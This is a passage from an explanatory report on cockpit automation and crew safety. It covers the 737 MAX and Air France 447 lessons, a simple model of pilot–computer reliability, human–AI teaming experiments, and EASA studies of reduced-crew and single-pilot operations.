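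In both cases the pilots suddenly had to take over a task they had not expected. The Air France crew had to hand-fly at high altitude. The MAX crews were already flying by hand, but they had to regain control of the stabiliser from software that kept moving it.

A safety assessment that treats equipment failures and crew errors as independent will badly underestimate this risk. Suppose a sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours and one crew in 10,000 cannot cope with the resulting stabiliser movement. Multiplying the two gives one disaster in a billion hours, the limit for catastrophic failures. But if the same sensor failure also sets off false warnings that leave one crew in ten unable to cope, there will be a disaster every million hours, even though the sensor is just as reliable.

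The accidents differ in how much the automation did wrong. The A330's computers were right to reject the false speeds, and in the simulation without the pilot's inputs the aircraft stayed close to its altitude for the 49 seconds or so after the autopilot disconnected. The MAX's software, MCAS, pushed a healthy aircraft towards the ground. Without it, the crews would still have had the false stall warning and the disagreeing displays, but the stabiliser would not have kept pushing the nose down. Better piloting could have saved all three flights, but the MAX crews had to overcome a much more serious design fault.

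### What changed, and what had not by 2026

Boeing rewrote MCAS to compare both sensors. In October 2019, Boeing said that the new version would work only if the sensors agreed, would activate once rather than repeatedly, and would never push so hard that pilots could not override it with the control column. Comparing two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, but the software can switch MCAS off if they disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

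Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. The FAA allowed it to return in November 2020 with the new software, a working alert for disagreement between the sensors, rerouted wiring and revised checklists. It also required MAX pilots to train in a simulator, although Boeing had originally marketed the aircraft as one that existing 737 pilots could fly without such training. These changes apply to every MAX in service in 2026.

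The problem of too many simultaneous alerts has been slower to fix. In 2012 the BEA complained that the Air France crew got no message that their speed readings disagreed, and it recommended that EASA look into a dedicated warning. According to the NTSB, that recommendation was closed by February 2019, the month before the Ethiopian crash, with the response rated only "partially adequate". After the crash, the NTSB asked the FAA to require systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts appear together.

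In 2020 Congress required new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help crews set priorities. Two years later it exempted the remaining versions of the MAX, provided that Boeing add a third, calculated estimate of angle of attack and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must add both to older MAXs within three years of the MAX 10's certification, so in 2026 that deadline is still years away.

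The quickest change for Airbus was to the probes. Within three months of the Air France crash, EASA required airlines to replace the type of probe that had iced up. The old certification standard had covered icing only up to about 30,000 feet and had not included ice crystals. American and European rules added ice crystal requirements for new designs in 2014 and 2015. If the probes fail, some newer Airbuses can also estimate their speed from their angle of attack and weight.

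Since 2016, European airlines have had to train pilots to prevent and recover from losses of control. Since 2019, American airline pilots have had to practise flying by hand without reliable airspeed and recovering from a full stall in a simulator. This training fills the gaps that the BEA found in the Air France crew's training, but pilots who know a stall is coming still get little practice at recognising one.

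The assumption that pilots will respond correctly has changed least. Under the FAA's 2024 guidance, manufacturers may still rely on a correct response if it is reasonable to expect one. The NTSB had asked for validated methods of testing this assumption. A good test would start with the failed sensor, reproduce every alert it causes and use ordinary airline pilots who do not know what is coming.

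Such a test could expose a bad assumption with only a few crews. If three out of ten failed, the design would need to change. Proving an assumption safe would take far more crews. To be 95% confident that fewer than one crew in 1,000 would fail, a manufacturer would have to test about 3,000 crews without a failure.

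## Are pilots and computers together safer than either alone?

On today's airliners they probably are, although nobody has measured it. Engineers designed the computers to leave serious problems to a crew, so the computers would do badly without one. It is less certain that a crew would still help if engineers built a computer to fly alone from the start. The argument for flying with both has three premises:

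1. Pilots and computers fail in different ways, so they seldom fail together.
2. Each can detect the other's dangerous failures.
3. Each can act in time to correct them.

Each of these premises is sometimes false. Ice in the speed probes of Air France 447 disabled the automation and misled the pilots at the same moment. The autopilot on Helios 522 could not detect that the crew was unconscious. On Asiana 214, the instructor noticed the low speed too late to climb away. Pairing pilots with computers can also cause new failures, such as the Asiana crew's mistaken belief that the autothrottle was controlling their speed. The pair is safer only if it prevents more accidents than it causes.

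### A simple model

A short formula shows how these parts fit together:

accident rate of the pair = h(1 − c_a) + a(1 − c_h) + i

Here h is how often the crew makes a dangerous error, and a is how often the automation fails dangerously. The automation catches a share c_a of the crew's errors, and the crew catches a share c_h of the automation's failures. The last term, i, is the rate of accidents that pairing the crew with automation causes.

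In an invented example, the crew makes 100 dangerous errors in a million flights and the automation fails 200 times. Each catches 99% of the other's failures, so one crew error and two automation failures lead to accidents. The pairing itself causes one more, for a total of four accidents, compared with 100 for the crew alone. Real airlines have far fewer accidents than this, so only the comparisons matter.

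| Invented case | Crew alone, accidents per million flights | Automation alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | 100 | 200 | 4 |
| The crew catches only 50% of the automation's failures | 100 | 200 | 102 |
| The automation fails only once in a million flights | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| The automation fails 20 times in a million flights, and the crew catches 90% | 100 | 20 | 4 |

If the crew catches only half of the automation's failures, the pair is no safer than the crew alone. If the automation becomes extremely reliable, the pair has about twice as many accidents as the automation alone, because nearly all the accidents come from the crew's uncaught errors and the problems of working together. With a perfect computer, this pair would still have two accidents per million flights.

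The pair is safer than the automation alone only if the crew's rescues outnumber the total of its uncaught errors and the accidents the pairing creates, that is, if a × c_h > h(1 − c_a) + i. With the catch rates and other numbers from the first case, the crew makes flying safer if the automation fails more than about twice in a million flights.

The last row of the table allows for complacency. The automation is ten times more reliable than in the first case, but the crew checks it less carefully and misses ten times as large a share of its failures, so the number of accidents stays the same. Real crews might lose more or less vigilance than this, and no one has measured how catch rates change when failures are as rare as they are on airliners.

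The formula also assumes a crew makes the same number of errors with or without automation. But pilots who flew every flight by hand would be more practised, though also busier and more tired.

### When one fault affects both partners

The model fails for common-cause failures because the crew's average catch rate no longer applies. Suppose that a tenth of the automation's failures also give the pilots false information, and that the crew catches only 20% of those but still catches 99% of the rest. The pair now has about 20 accidents per million flights instead of four, and common-cause failures cause roughly 16 of them. Researchers who measured the crew's catch rate only on simple faults would predict a fifth of the actual accidents.

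Engineers had a similar problem when they tried to make software safer by having several teams write the same program. The computers would run all the versions and take a vote, so that one team's mistake could not control the aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered three versions that each run once a second and give one wrong answer in a million. Two versions will be wrong together about once in 93 million hours if their mistakes are independent, but the system could fail as often as about once in a hundred hours if they are not.

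Separate teams make some of the same mistakes. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, researchers ran 27 versions of one program on a million sets of inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Ordinary testing can miss the tendency of two versions to fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a test lasting 100 years would probably not reveal it. Engineers who assumed independence would believe the system was about a thousand times safer than it was.

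Pilots and computers differ much more than two programs do, so their failures should be more independent. But pilots and computers use the same sensors, and the same manufacturer often writes both the software and the crew's instructions. Boeing, for example, designed MCAS and wrote the manual that left it out.

### The case for removing the pilots

Until the mid-2000s, Boeing's yearly accident summaries listed the flight crew as the primary cause of 55% to 80% of accidents. Some people conclude from such figures that removing pilots would prevent most accidents, as Uber argued when it was planning its flying taxis.

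Computers have safety advantages over pilots. They do not get tired, and a computer would have no motive to crash an airliner deliberately, as the first officer of Germanwings 9525 did. When engineers learn something from an accident, they can update every aircraft of that type, while each pilot has to learn the lesson separately.

But accident records leave out the flights that pilots saved, which was the point of Holbrook's ratio. In the first case in the table, investigators would see four accidents per million flights. One would begin with a crew error, two with automation failures that the crew missed, and one with a misunderstanding between the crew and the automation. Human error would contribute to all four, but removing the crew would raise the number to 200.

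In the case with very reliable automation, there would be about two accidents, and human error would again contribute to practically all of them. Removing the crew would halve the number of accidents. The share of accidents involving human error is almost the same in both cases, so it does not indicate whether removing pilots would help.

Removing pilots would not remove human error, because people would still design the aircraft, write its software, maintain it and plan its flights. A pilot's mistake usually affects one flight, whereas a software mistake can affect a whole fleet. After the JetBlue pitch-down in 2025, airlines had to correct about 6,000 aircraft. With no pilots on board to work around a newly discovered fault, an airline might have to ground every affected aircraft until engineers fixed it.

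We also can't predict how often a pilotless airliner would fail from how often today's automation fails. Current autopilots may disconnect when they lose reliable speed readings, because a crew is there to take over. An aircraft without pilots would need another way to keep flying. It might fail less often than today's automation, but its extra software could also contain new faults.

### Experiments outside the cockpit

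Researchers in other fields can give the same task to people, to a computer, and to both together, a comparison that airlines cannot run. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The tasks included classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code.

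The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| How people and AI together compared with... | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The people, in tasks where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| The AI, in tasks where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
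| Whichever was better alone, in tasks that involved making a decision | −0.27 |
| Whichever was better alone, in tasks that involved creating something | +0.19 (could be chance) |

People usually did better with AI's help than alone. But when the AI was better than the people, the two together usually did worse than the AI alone.

In one experiment, people working with an AI saw its answer before giving their own. On the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. On the task of classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

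If the people and the AI had made unrelated mistakes, and the people had always sided with whichever was right, together they would have scored about 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds. They came much closer to this on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Two partners therefore benefit from making different mistakes only if someone can recognise which one is wrong.

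A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average result was +0.22, but with so little data it could easily have been due to chance.

The same researchers' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) and worse than the better of the two alone (−0.35). This time, dividing the work between them was associated with significantly better results, but experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways that could explain the link. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Still, the main pattern matches that of the earlier analysis, which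 covered almost entirely different studies.

### Would pilots do better than the people in these experiments?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues argue that the 2024 analysis was too pessimistic because most of its experiments gave people little chance to learn. They re-examined all 74 papers used in that analysis. In a typical study, people had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice, and never found out whether their answers were right.

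Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. When people received both these answers and explanations of the AI's reasoning, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (about +0.30), although the range of uncertainty included zero. When people received only explanations, the combination did clearly worse than the better partner (−0.31). No study had compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment, so Berger and colleagues could not show that feedback caused the improvement.

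Airline pilots have thousands of hours of practice, so the poor results from untrained people probably understate what pilots can do. But experience teaches them less about the automation's rarest failures. A crew that climbs away from a terrain warning in cloud may never find out how close the ground was. Simulator instructors could mix true and false warnings and tell the crew afterwards which were which.

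Showing when a computer is likely to be wrong may also help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports an experiment with several AIs that were each correct 66% of the time. People were more likely to beat both their own score alone and the AI's when the AI was better at giving higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones. In the 2024 analysis, showing people the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average, perhaps because confidence is useful only if it separates right answers from wrong ones. An aircraft could give its crew similar help by showing which data its computers have identified as possibly wrong, which Air France 447 did not do.

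All these experiments are weak evidence about whole flights. They measured performance on tasks that people or AI often got wrong, while airline safety depends on failures that happen once in millions of flights. A pilot might usually land less smoothly than the autopilot but save the aircraft when the autopilot fails. The 2024 analysis also included only tasks that people and AI could each do alone. Flying an airliner isn't always such a task, because some control corrections are too fast for a person to make and some emergencies are ones the computers aren't programmed to handle.

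The results are more useful for decisions that a pilot and a computer can both make. Since the Überlingen collision, for example, pilots have had to obey the collision avoidance system rather than a controller in almost every case. That rule fits the finding that people tend to make outcomes worse when they have the final say over a computer that is better at the task. But when choosing a diversion airport, the captain may know about damage or a sick passenger when the computer does not, so giving the captain the final say probably helps, at least with today's flight computers.

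### Switching control

In most of those experiments, the computer gave advice and a person decided. Pilots and autopilots also take turns flying, so in theory whichever is better suited to each moment could be in control. But each switch is risky because the one taking over may not be ready.

In *Flip Co-op*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2025) worked out mathematically when a person and a computer with the same goal should hand control to each other, if the person can override the computer. The computer's designers estimate how well the rest of the task would go under each controller. The two should switch only if the expected improvement is greater than what is lost by switching. The calculation also includes the chance that the person will not step in when they should.

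*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) then tested this approach by simulating a small four-rotor drone that had to descend to a target height within three seconds. The simulated person corrected errors quickly but with a lot of effort, while the computer was slower and used less effort. A lower total penalty meant a better result.

| Who controlled the drone | Total cost |
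|---|---|
| The person or the computer, according to the calculation | 40.5 |
| The person throughout | 43.2 |
| The computer throughout | 45.6 |
| The person whenever the drone was too far off target, otherwise the computer | 55.3 |

Calculated switching was 6% better than leaving the person in control. A simpler rule, which called on the person only when the drone was well off target, did worse than having either the person or the computer fly throughout. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to unnecessary switches, but the simpler rule switched less than once per run on average, compared with 1.8 times for the calculated method. The timing probably mattered more, because the simulation penalized a switch more heavily the further the drone was from its target, and the simpler rule called on the person when the drone was already far off.

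An autopilot that disconnects when conditions exceed its limits also hands over at a difficult moment. The drone results support designing earlier handovers, while the aircraft is still stable. They cannot show how much this would help a real crew, because the researchers modeled the person as a set of equations and chose the penalty for each switch themselves.

A computer can also add its own commands to the pilot's instead of taking turns. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) simulated an F-16 whose pilot tried to follow a changing pitch angle. When the computer's assistance worked properly, it reduced the average error by 30%. Uzun and Yildiz then made the assistance drift, freeze, work in reverse or become 35 times too strong. These faults increased the error by between 8% and 77%.

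An earlier design limited the assistance by keeping the pilot's workload within a range calculated from the aircraft's current motion. But faulty assistance changed that motion, so the range shifted too, and the computer kept accepting the bad commands. Uzun and Yildiz instead calculated how the aircraft would move if the pilot were flying alone, and limited how far the assistance could take it from that path. With this limit, none of the four faults increased the error by more than about 11%.

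The protection also reduced the benefit of working assistance from 30% to 13%. The simulation used an equation in place of a pilot. All four faults were in the assistance commands, so the simulation did not test false sensor readings like those that activated MCAS. Designers can still take a useful principle from it, which is to avoid judging whether a computer is behaving safely by measurements that its own mistakes can distort.

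### Why nobody has tested it directly

Airlines fly only with pilots and computers together, so their flights don't provide a direct test of whether the combination is safer than either alone. That test would compare three fleets of similar airliners on similar routes, one with pilots only, one with computers only and one with both.

The kinds of accidents that terrain warnings and envelope protection are meant to prevent became much rarer once crews had those systems. Although other improvements contributed, this is fairly good evidence that crews are safer with computers than without them. There is no comparable evidence that adding a crew makes a computer-flown airliner safer, because nobody has operated a fleet of pilotless airliners to compare against.

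The loss rates of military drones cannot show what would happen if an airline removed the pilots from an Airbus. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared three types of unmanned reconnaissance aircraft with six crewed types that had similar missions, and found that the unmanned aircraft were destroyed at a considerably higher rate. But they were also cheaper to buy and flew longer missions, and commanders may accept more risk with them because they carry no crew who could be killed or captured.

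People still control many of these aircraft. Crews on the ground fly the MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone. Task & Purpose, a US military news site, counted 12 Reapers lost in non-combat accidents since 2021. Investigators linked some of the losses to mechanical failures, including a propeller that came off over the Mediterranean, and others to mistakes by pilots on the ground.

Even if an airline were willing to try a pilotless airliner, proving it safe would take a very long time. The goal might be to show that it has fewer than one fatal accident in 10 million flights, a little better than today's rate. If the true rate were exactly one in 10 million, the chance of completing n flights without a fatal accident would be (1 − 1/10,000,000)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% after about 30 million flights, so the airline would need that many without a fatal accident to be 95% confident of meeting the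 goal. A single fatal accident would raise the requirement to about 47 million flights.

IATA counted 38.7 million airline flights worldwide in 2025, so the world's airlines could make 30 million in about nine months. But a new type of aircraft would start with a small fleet. If 500 of them each made four flights a day, a test of 30 million flights would take 41 years.

Testing the flight software by itself is even harder, because its permitted failure rate is lower. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average to see one failure. Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could predict the final failure rate from how quickly they found and fixed bugs. Using data from six programs, they calculated that finding just the last bug necessary to reach the target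 would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

With modern computing, a million simulated copies could complete the flight hours of that 114-year test in a little over a year. But a simulation includes only the situations that engineers think to include or that its software can generate. One that left out ice crystals in the speed probes could run for billions of hours without reproducing the failure that began the Air France accident.

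Real flights would include such surprises, but over a 41-year test the manufacturer would change the software many times. Each change could introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the count of safe flights would have to start again.

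## Could one pilot with better automation replace two?

Nobody has yet shown that one pilot with better automation could replace two on a large airliner, but manufacturers have asked European regulators to consider two ways of flying with fewer people at the controls. In extended minimum crew operations (eMCO), two pilots are aboard, but one sleeps during part of the cruise while the other flies alone. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is aboard from takeoff to landing.

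During eMCO, one pilot flies alone for a few hours in the quietest part of the flight and can wake another pilot if needed. A single-pilot flight has no second pilot to catch mistakes at any stage, even near the ground, where there is least time to recover from them.

European rules currently require two pilots at the controls of every passenger jet and of any airliner with more than nine passenger seats, according to EASA. A single pilot may fly passengers commercially at night or on instruments only if the aircraft is a turboprop with nine seats or fewer.

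### What the manufacturers want

Very long flights carry a third or fourth pilot so that someone can sleep while two others fly. With eMCO, one pilot could fly while the other rests, so a flight that now needs three pilots would need only two. According to Werfelman's *Cutting Back?* (2018), the usual motives for smaller crews are the cost of employing pilots and the difficulty of finding and training enough of them.

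EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to study whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA requires an equivalent level of safety, meaning that a new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. In the study's main report, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) doubted that airlines would save anything under present rules. Airlines would have to pay for new automation, procedures and training, and would gain only if regulators also let two pilots work longer flights, which Zon and Roelen saw no sign of.

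The main commercial attraction of eMCO therefore depends on a rule change that the study did not assume. The change would also affect safety. If a long flight were legal only because each pilot had slept, waking a colleague early might mean landing short of the destination. A pilot flying alone and unsure about a problem would then have a strong reason to let the other sleep.

*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) lists seven design aims for eMCO that Airbus presented in 2022. The aircraft should manage incapacitation and drowsiness, reduce workload, help with system failures, withstand abnormal events better, limit errors, preserve the pilot's role and allow a safe toilet break. Manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems that would achieve these aims, so the study could assess what a lone pilot would need but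 not whether the manufacturers' equipment would provide it.

Pilots already fly alone for short periods. Under "controlled rest", one pilot may nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes and then has 20 minutes to wake up properly. An eMCO rest period would last two to two and a half hours.

### Twenty-five situations with one pilot awake

Zon and Roelen worked through 25 situations that can arise in cruise, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, and compared a lone pilot with a normal crew. They assumed some automation that many of today's airliners lack.

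| Situation | What would help the lone pilot | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of cabin pressure | The aircraft starts an emergency descent by itself | At 35,000 feet the sleeping pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on a mask |
| Another aircraft too close | The autopilot flies the avoidance manoeuvre | The manoeuvre may startle the pilot, with no colleague to help |
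| Engine failure | The display prompts each step of the checklist | Nobody checks the pilot's decisions and actions |
| Smoke from an unknown source | The pilot can wake the other one at once | The helper is barely awake, and the search for the source is demanding |
| Seriously ill passenger | The crew has prepared diversion plans before the flight | Nobody checks the choice of airport |
| Unexpected change of speed or pitch | The pilot ends the rest period | One fault may produce several alerts, and the pilot must act before help is ready |

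The case in the last row resembles Air France 447, whose captain returned from his rest too late to save it. A pilot waking from deep sleep would probably not have done better. But that aircraft had two pilots at the controls throughout and still stalled. An autopilot that could keep flying through such a failure might have helped more than the second pilot did.

### Waking up to an engine fire

People think less clearly just after waking, a state called sleep inertia. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”*, tested its effect in an A320 simulator in Germany. Five crews arrived at 3 a.m. after an average of 3.6 hours' sleep. At 6:30 the first officer put on a sleep mask and settled down in his cockpit seat, with electrodes on his face to record his sleep, while the captain flew alone.

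For three of the crews, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes later. The two first officers with usable sleep recordings had slept for an average of 38 minutes and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. The other two crews completed the full two-and-a-half-hour rest period. They faced the same fire 40 minutes after it ended, when the first officer had been awake for about an hour.

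| Average time from the fire warning | First officer awake for an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust lever to idle | 0.9 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Warning cleared | 2.3 | 6.1 |

The study's most encouraging result for eMCO is that crews with a newly woken pilot fought the fire about as quickly as the others. They took longer to clear the warning, mostly because one crew needed 11 minutes, but Fischer and colleagues do not consider that step urgent. However, one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, and his captain had to do both jobs.

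The researchers wanted ten crews, each flying both versions, but recruited only five in ten months, too few for a statistical test. They suspected that the hours, the lack of a fee and the political sensitivity of the subject had put pilots off. The conditions were also fairly easy for the pilots who slept, since all of them woke from light sleep in the morning. Waking from deep sleep in the middle of the night is harder. The experiment also mainly measured speed, while sleep inertia usually harms accuracy more.

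Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had nodded off for a moment. One suggested that in an emergency, a pilot who had been flying alone for hours might be a bigger problem than one who had just woken. The captains were not allowed coffee or food, which would normally have helped. They also moved less and made fewer calls than they wanted to, for fear of waking the first officer.

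The two first officers who had the full rest period slept for 99 minutes on average, but afterwards only one was noticeably less tired than his captain.

### Two emergencies on an A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) tested how splitting up a crew affects decisions. Nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. On one flight, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. On the other, two hydraulic systems failed between Scotland and Iceland.

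The captain left the simulator before each emergency, but went to a briefing room or a coffee bar instead of to bed. The pilot left flying alone was a first officer in seven crews, a second officer in one and another captain in one. To allow for sleep inertia, the returning captain could not touch anything or join in a decision until 15 minutes after the call.

The lone pilots rated their mental workload on a scale from 0 to 10. The median was 3.0 for the ill passenger and 7.9 for the hydraulic failures, where two pilots gave the maximum score and two gave zero. After the captain rejoined, the median for the hydraulic failures was still 6.8. So most of the load seems to have come from the failure itself, although many captains had started helping early, which would have narrowed the gap between the two medians for the hydraulic failures.

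All nine pilots carried out the hydraulic checklist correctly on their own and switched off the right pumps. Returning captains rated their grasp of the situation higher than the lone pilots rated theirs. Many said they had caught up quickly using the A350's displays. But a returning captain may not know what he or she has missed, so these ratings are weak evidence of how well the captains understood the situation.

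Choosing an airport went less well. In eight of the 18 runs, the lone pilot picked one before the captain returned to duty, and the crew later changed four of those choices. One pilot headed for Lisbon after missing a notice that strong winds had closed it, and realised his mistake only when he went through the events with his captain. The mistake can't fairly be blamed entirely on his being alone, because a returning captain in another crew missed the same notice. Another pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while dealing with the first hydraulic fault, and found out from an alarm.

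In 11 of the 18 runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule by starting to work or make decisions before the time was up. Captains are responsible for the flight, and several said that sitting and watching felt artificial. Some first officers, however, put off a decision they thought belonged to the captain. One kept flying towards Iceland and away from the British airports while he waited, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible.

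Several pilots wanted to decide for themselves when they were fit to help. Zon and Roelen advise against relying on pilots' own judgment because people tend to overestimate how well they can perform just after waking.

None of the crews in either experiment flew the same emergency with two pilots on duty throughout, so the results can reveal problems with eMCO but cannot show whether it is worse than normal flying, or by how much. But several of the A350 pilots said the hydraulic failures would have been far harder to handle alone on an older Airbus, which supports the manufacturers' argument that a better cockpit can do part of a second pilot's work.

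### Noticing that a pilot has stopped coping

Two pilots monitor each other just by sitting side by side. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 simulator study in which one pilot pretended to become subtly incapacitated. The other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. Zon and Roelen treat that average as the standard for any replacement.

None of the proposed substitutes for a second pilot can reliably detect when the first is incapacitated. A camera can measure how often a pilot's eyelids close, but sunglasses or poor light may defeat it. Heart or brain sensors are more intrusive, and pilots would probably refuse to wear them. Software could look for illogical inputs, but a healthy pilot in cruise may have no reason to touch anything for a long time. Pilots could press a device at intervals to prove they are alert, as train drivers do, but a badly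 designed one would interrupt other work or raise false alarms.

Cabin crew could check on a lone pilot every 15 minutes. A pilot who collapsed at a random moment would wait seven and a half minutes on average to be found, five times as long as with a colleague in the next seat. A flight attendant might also not notice that a pilot who was still talking was confused, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

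Sudden, complete incapacitation is very rare, with a probability of around one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. Partial incapacitation seems to be much more common. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck report a survey in which European pilots had noticed a colleague subtly incapacitated about twice in every 1,000 flight hours. The survey did not define the term, and the answers probably included cases of severe tiredness. Pilots who had seen a case may also have been more likely to respond. But if the one-in-a-million figure is per flight hour, the survey's rate is 2,000 times higher. Even if the survey greatly exaggerated the rate, partial incapacitation would still be more common, and a system that detected only complete incapacitation would miss most cases.

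### Cross-checks, sleep and toilet breaks

A computer can cross-check predictable tasks, for instance by comparing the altitude a pilot has set with the one a controller sent by data link. Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace the second pilot's check on less predictable decisions. A lone pilot would have to check their own work, and someone who has misread a notice once may well misread it again.

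The length of the rest period is a compromise between the two pilots' needs. Research suggests that sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, and first officers in the A320 experiment took about 14 minutes to fall asleep. Allowing for both, a 150-minute rest period would leave about 100 minutes of sleep, and a 90-minute one about 40.

While the other pilot rests, the pilot flying has to stay strapped in. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average, so many would struggle to last two and a half hours, and illness or menstruation can make the need more urgent. If the pilot flying could not wait, the only person left at the controls might be someone who had just woken up. The A320 crews thought this could be a bigger problem than fatigue, and most wanted shorter rest periods.

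Zon and Roelen concluded in June 2025 that eMCO cannot currently be shown to be as safe as normal operations. They did not find that eMCO would cause more accidents, and they could not say whether the extra chance to sleep would leave pilots better rested overall.

The normal crew in this comparison is also less alert than one might assume. Many pilots in the survey said they had fallen asleep in the cockpit or had seen a colleague do so. Planned sleep might offset some of the risk of leaving one pilot alone earlier in the flight if it made both pilots more alert for the landing, where fatal accidents are far more common than in cruise. Nobody has measured the benefit or the risk well enough to compare them.

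### The NASA and FAA experiment

NASA and the FAA compared normal two-pilot crews with reduced crews and single pilots. They recruited 36 airline pilots, in 18 pairs, to fly a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque. In the reduced crew, one pilot rested behind a device that blocked sight and sound until the other asked for help. In the single-pilot version, one pilot was alone in the cockpit. Besides normal flights, the pilots faced six kinds of failure, including false airspeed readings, a fuel leak, a rudder trim that moved by itself and a hydraulic leak. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure* (Kramer, Etherington and colleagues, 2017) analyses the hydraulic leak.

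| Result | Two pilots | One flying, one resting | One pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload during failures | Lower than with one pilot | Lower than with one pilot | Significantly higher than in both other versions |
| Errors | Some | Some | More than with a resting pilot |
| Pilots' view of safety, normal flights | Completely acceptable or close to it | Completely acceptable or close to it | Unacceptable |
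| Pilots' view of safety during failures | Reduced, but mostly acceptable | Generally unacceptable | Generally completely unacceptable |
| Landed safely | All | All | All |

The researchers published these results in 2017, before they had finished analysing the errors. Two-pilot crews followed checklists more consistently and flew more accurately than pilots flying alone. They could also draw on two people's experience. Some crews knew of a suitable airport that few airlines use, and some worked out how to use uneven engine thrust to help balance the fuel. Pilots flying alone dropped tasks when they became overloaded, and that was when they missed steps or made mistakes.

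Everyone landed safely, even alone and with a serious failure, and supporters of smaller crews can cite this. But these landings are weak evidence about rare disasters. If 3% of lone pilots crashed after failures like these, 100 flights in a row would still end safely about 5% of the time. The errors are better evidence because there were enough of them to compare, and they support having a second pilot.

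The cockpit had no new technology to replace the missing pilot, so the experiment is a fair test of flying today's 737 alone but not of flying the aircraft that manufacturers have in mind. The resting pilots also did not have to sleep. One participant told the researchers that reduced crews would be fine if the other pilot could be back within 90 seconds, but sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes.

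The pilots knew which arrangement they were judging, so their safety ratings could reflect professional loyalty as well as experience. But they did not reject every crew reduction. Many saw the resting arrangement as a possible remedy for fatigue, and they rated it as highly as a full crew when nothing went wrong.

### The Cessna Citation exemptions

Business jets offer evidence from real flights. Regulators have approved several small jets for one pilot, including the Pilatus PC-24, the HondaJet and some Cessna Citations. Some other Citations normally need two, but the FAA had granted exemptions that let pilots with extra training fly them alone. It withdrew those exemptions in September 2026, citing an accident rate twice that of two-pilot flights and widespread failure to comply with the training conditions.

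The second reason makes the first harder to interpret. Suppose two-pilot flights and solo flights by properly trained pilots both have one accident per 100,000 flights, while solo flights by improperly trained pilots have three. If half of the solo flights have an improperly trained pilot, the overall solo rate will be two per 100,000, double the two-pilot rate, even though flying alone does no harm in itself. The solo rate would also be double if training made no difference and flying alone doubled the risk for everyone.

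The kind of flying also matters. An owner travelling to a small airfield may fly less often, and with less support, than two professionals working for a charter company. A fair comparison would match pilots with similar experience, flying the same models on similar trips, and count properly trained solo pilots separately. Even that comparison might be inconclusive, because each group would have few accidents.

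The cause may not have mattered much to the FAA's decision. The FAA had allowed solo flying on the condition that pilots trained for it, and many did not. A safety case for eMCO would also depend on people following rules when nobody is watching, and the A350 captains broke the sleep-recovery rule in most of their runs even though researchers were sitting behind them.

In October 2026 there was talk of another way to allow the affected Citations to be flown by a single pilot. If it also relies on training, its safety will depend partly on someone checking that the training happens.

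### One pilot from takeoff to landing

Small jets are not a direct model for airliners. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck note that regulators accept a lower level of safety from small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people. An airliner can carry ten to a hundred times as many passengers.

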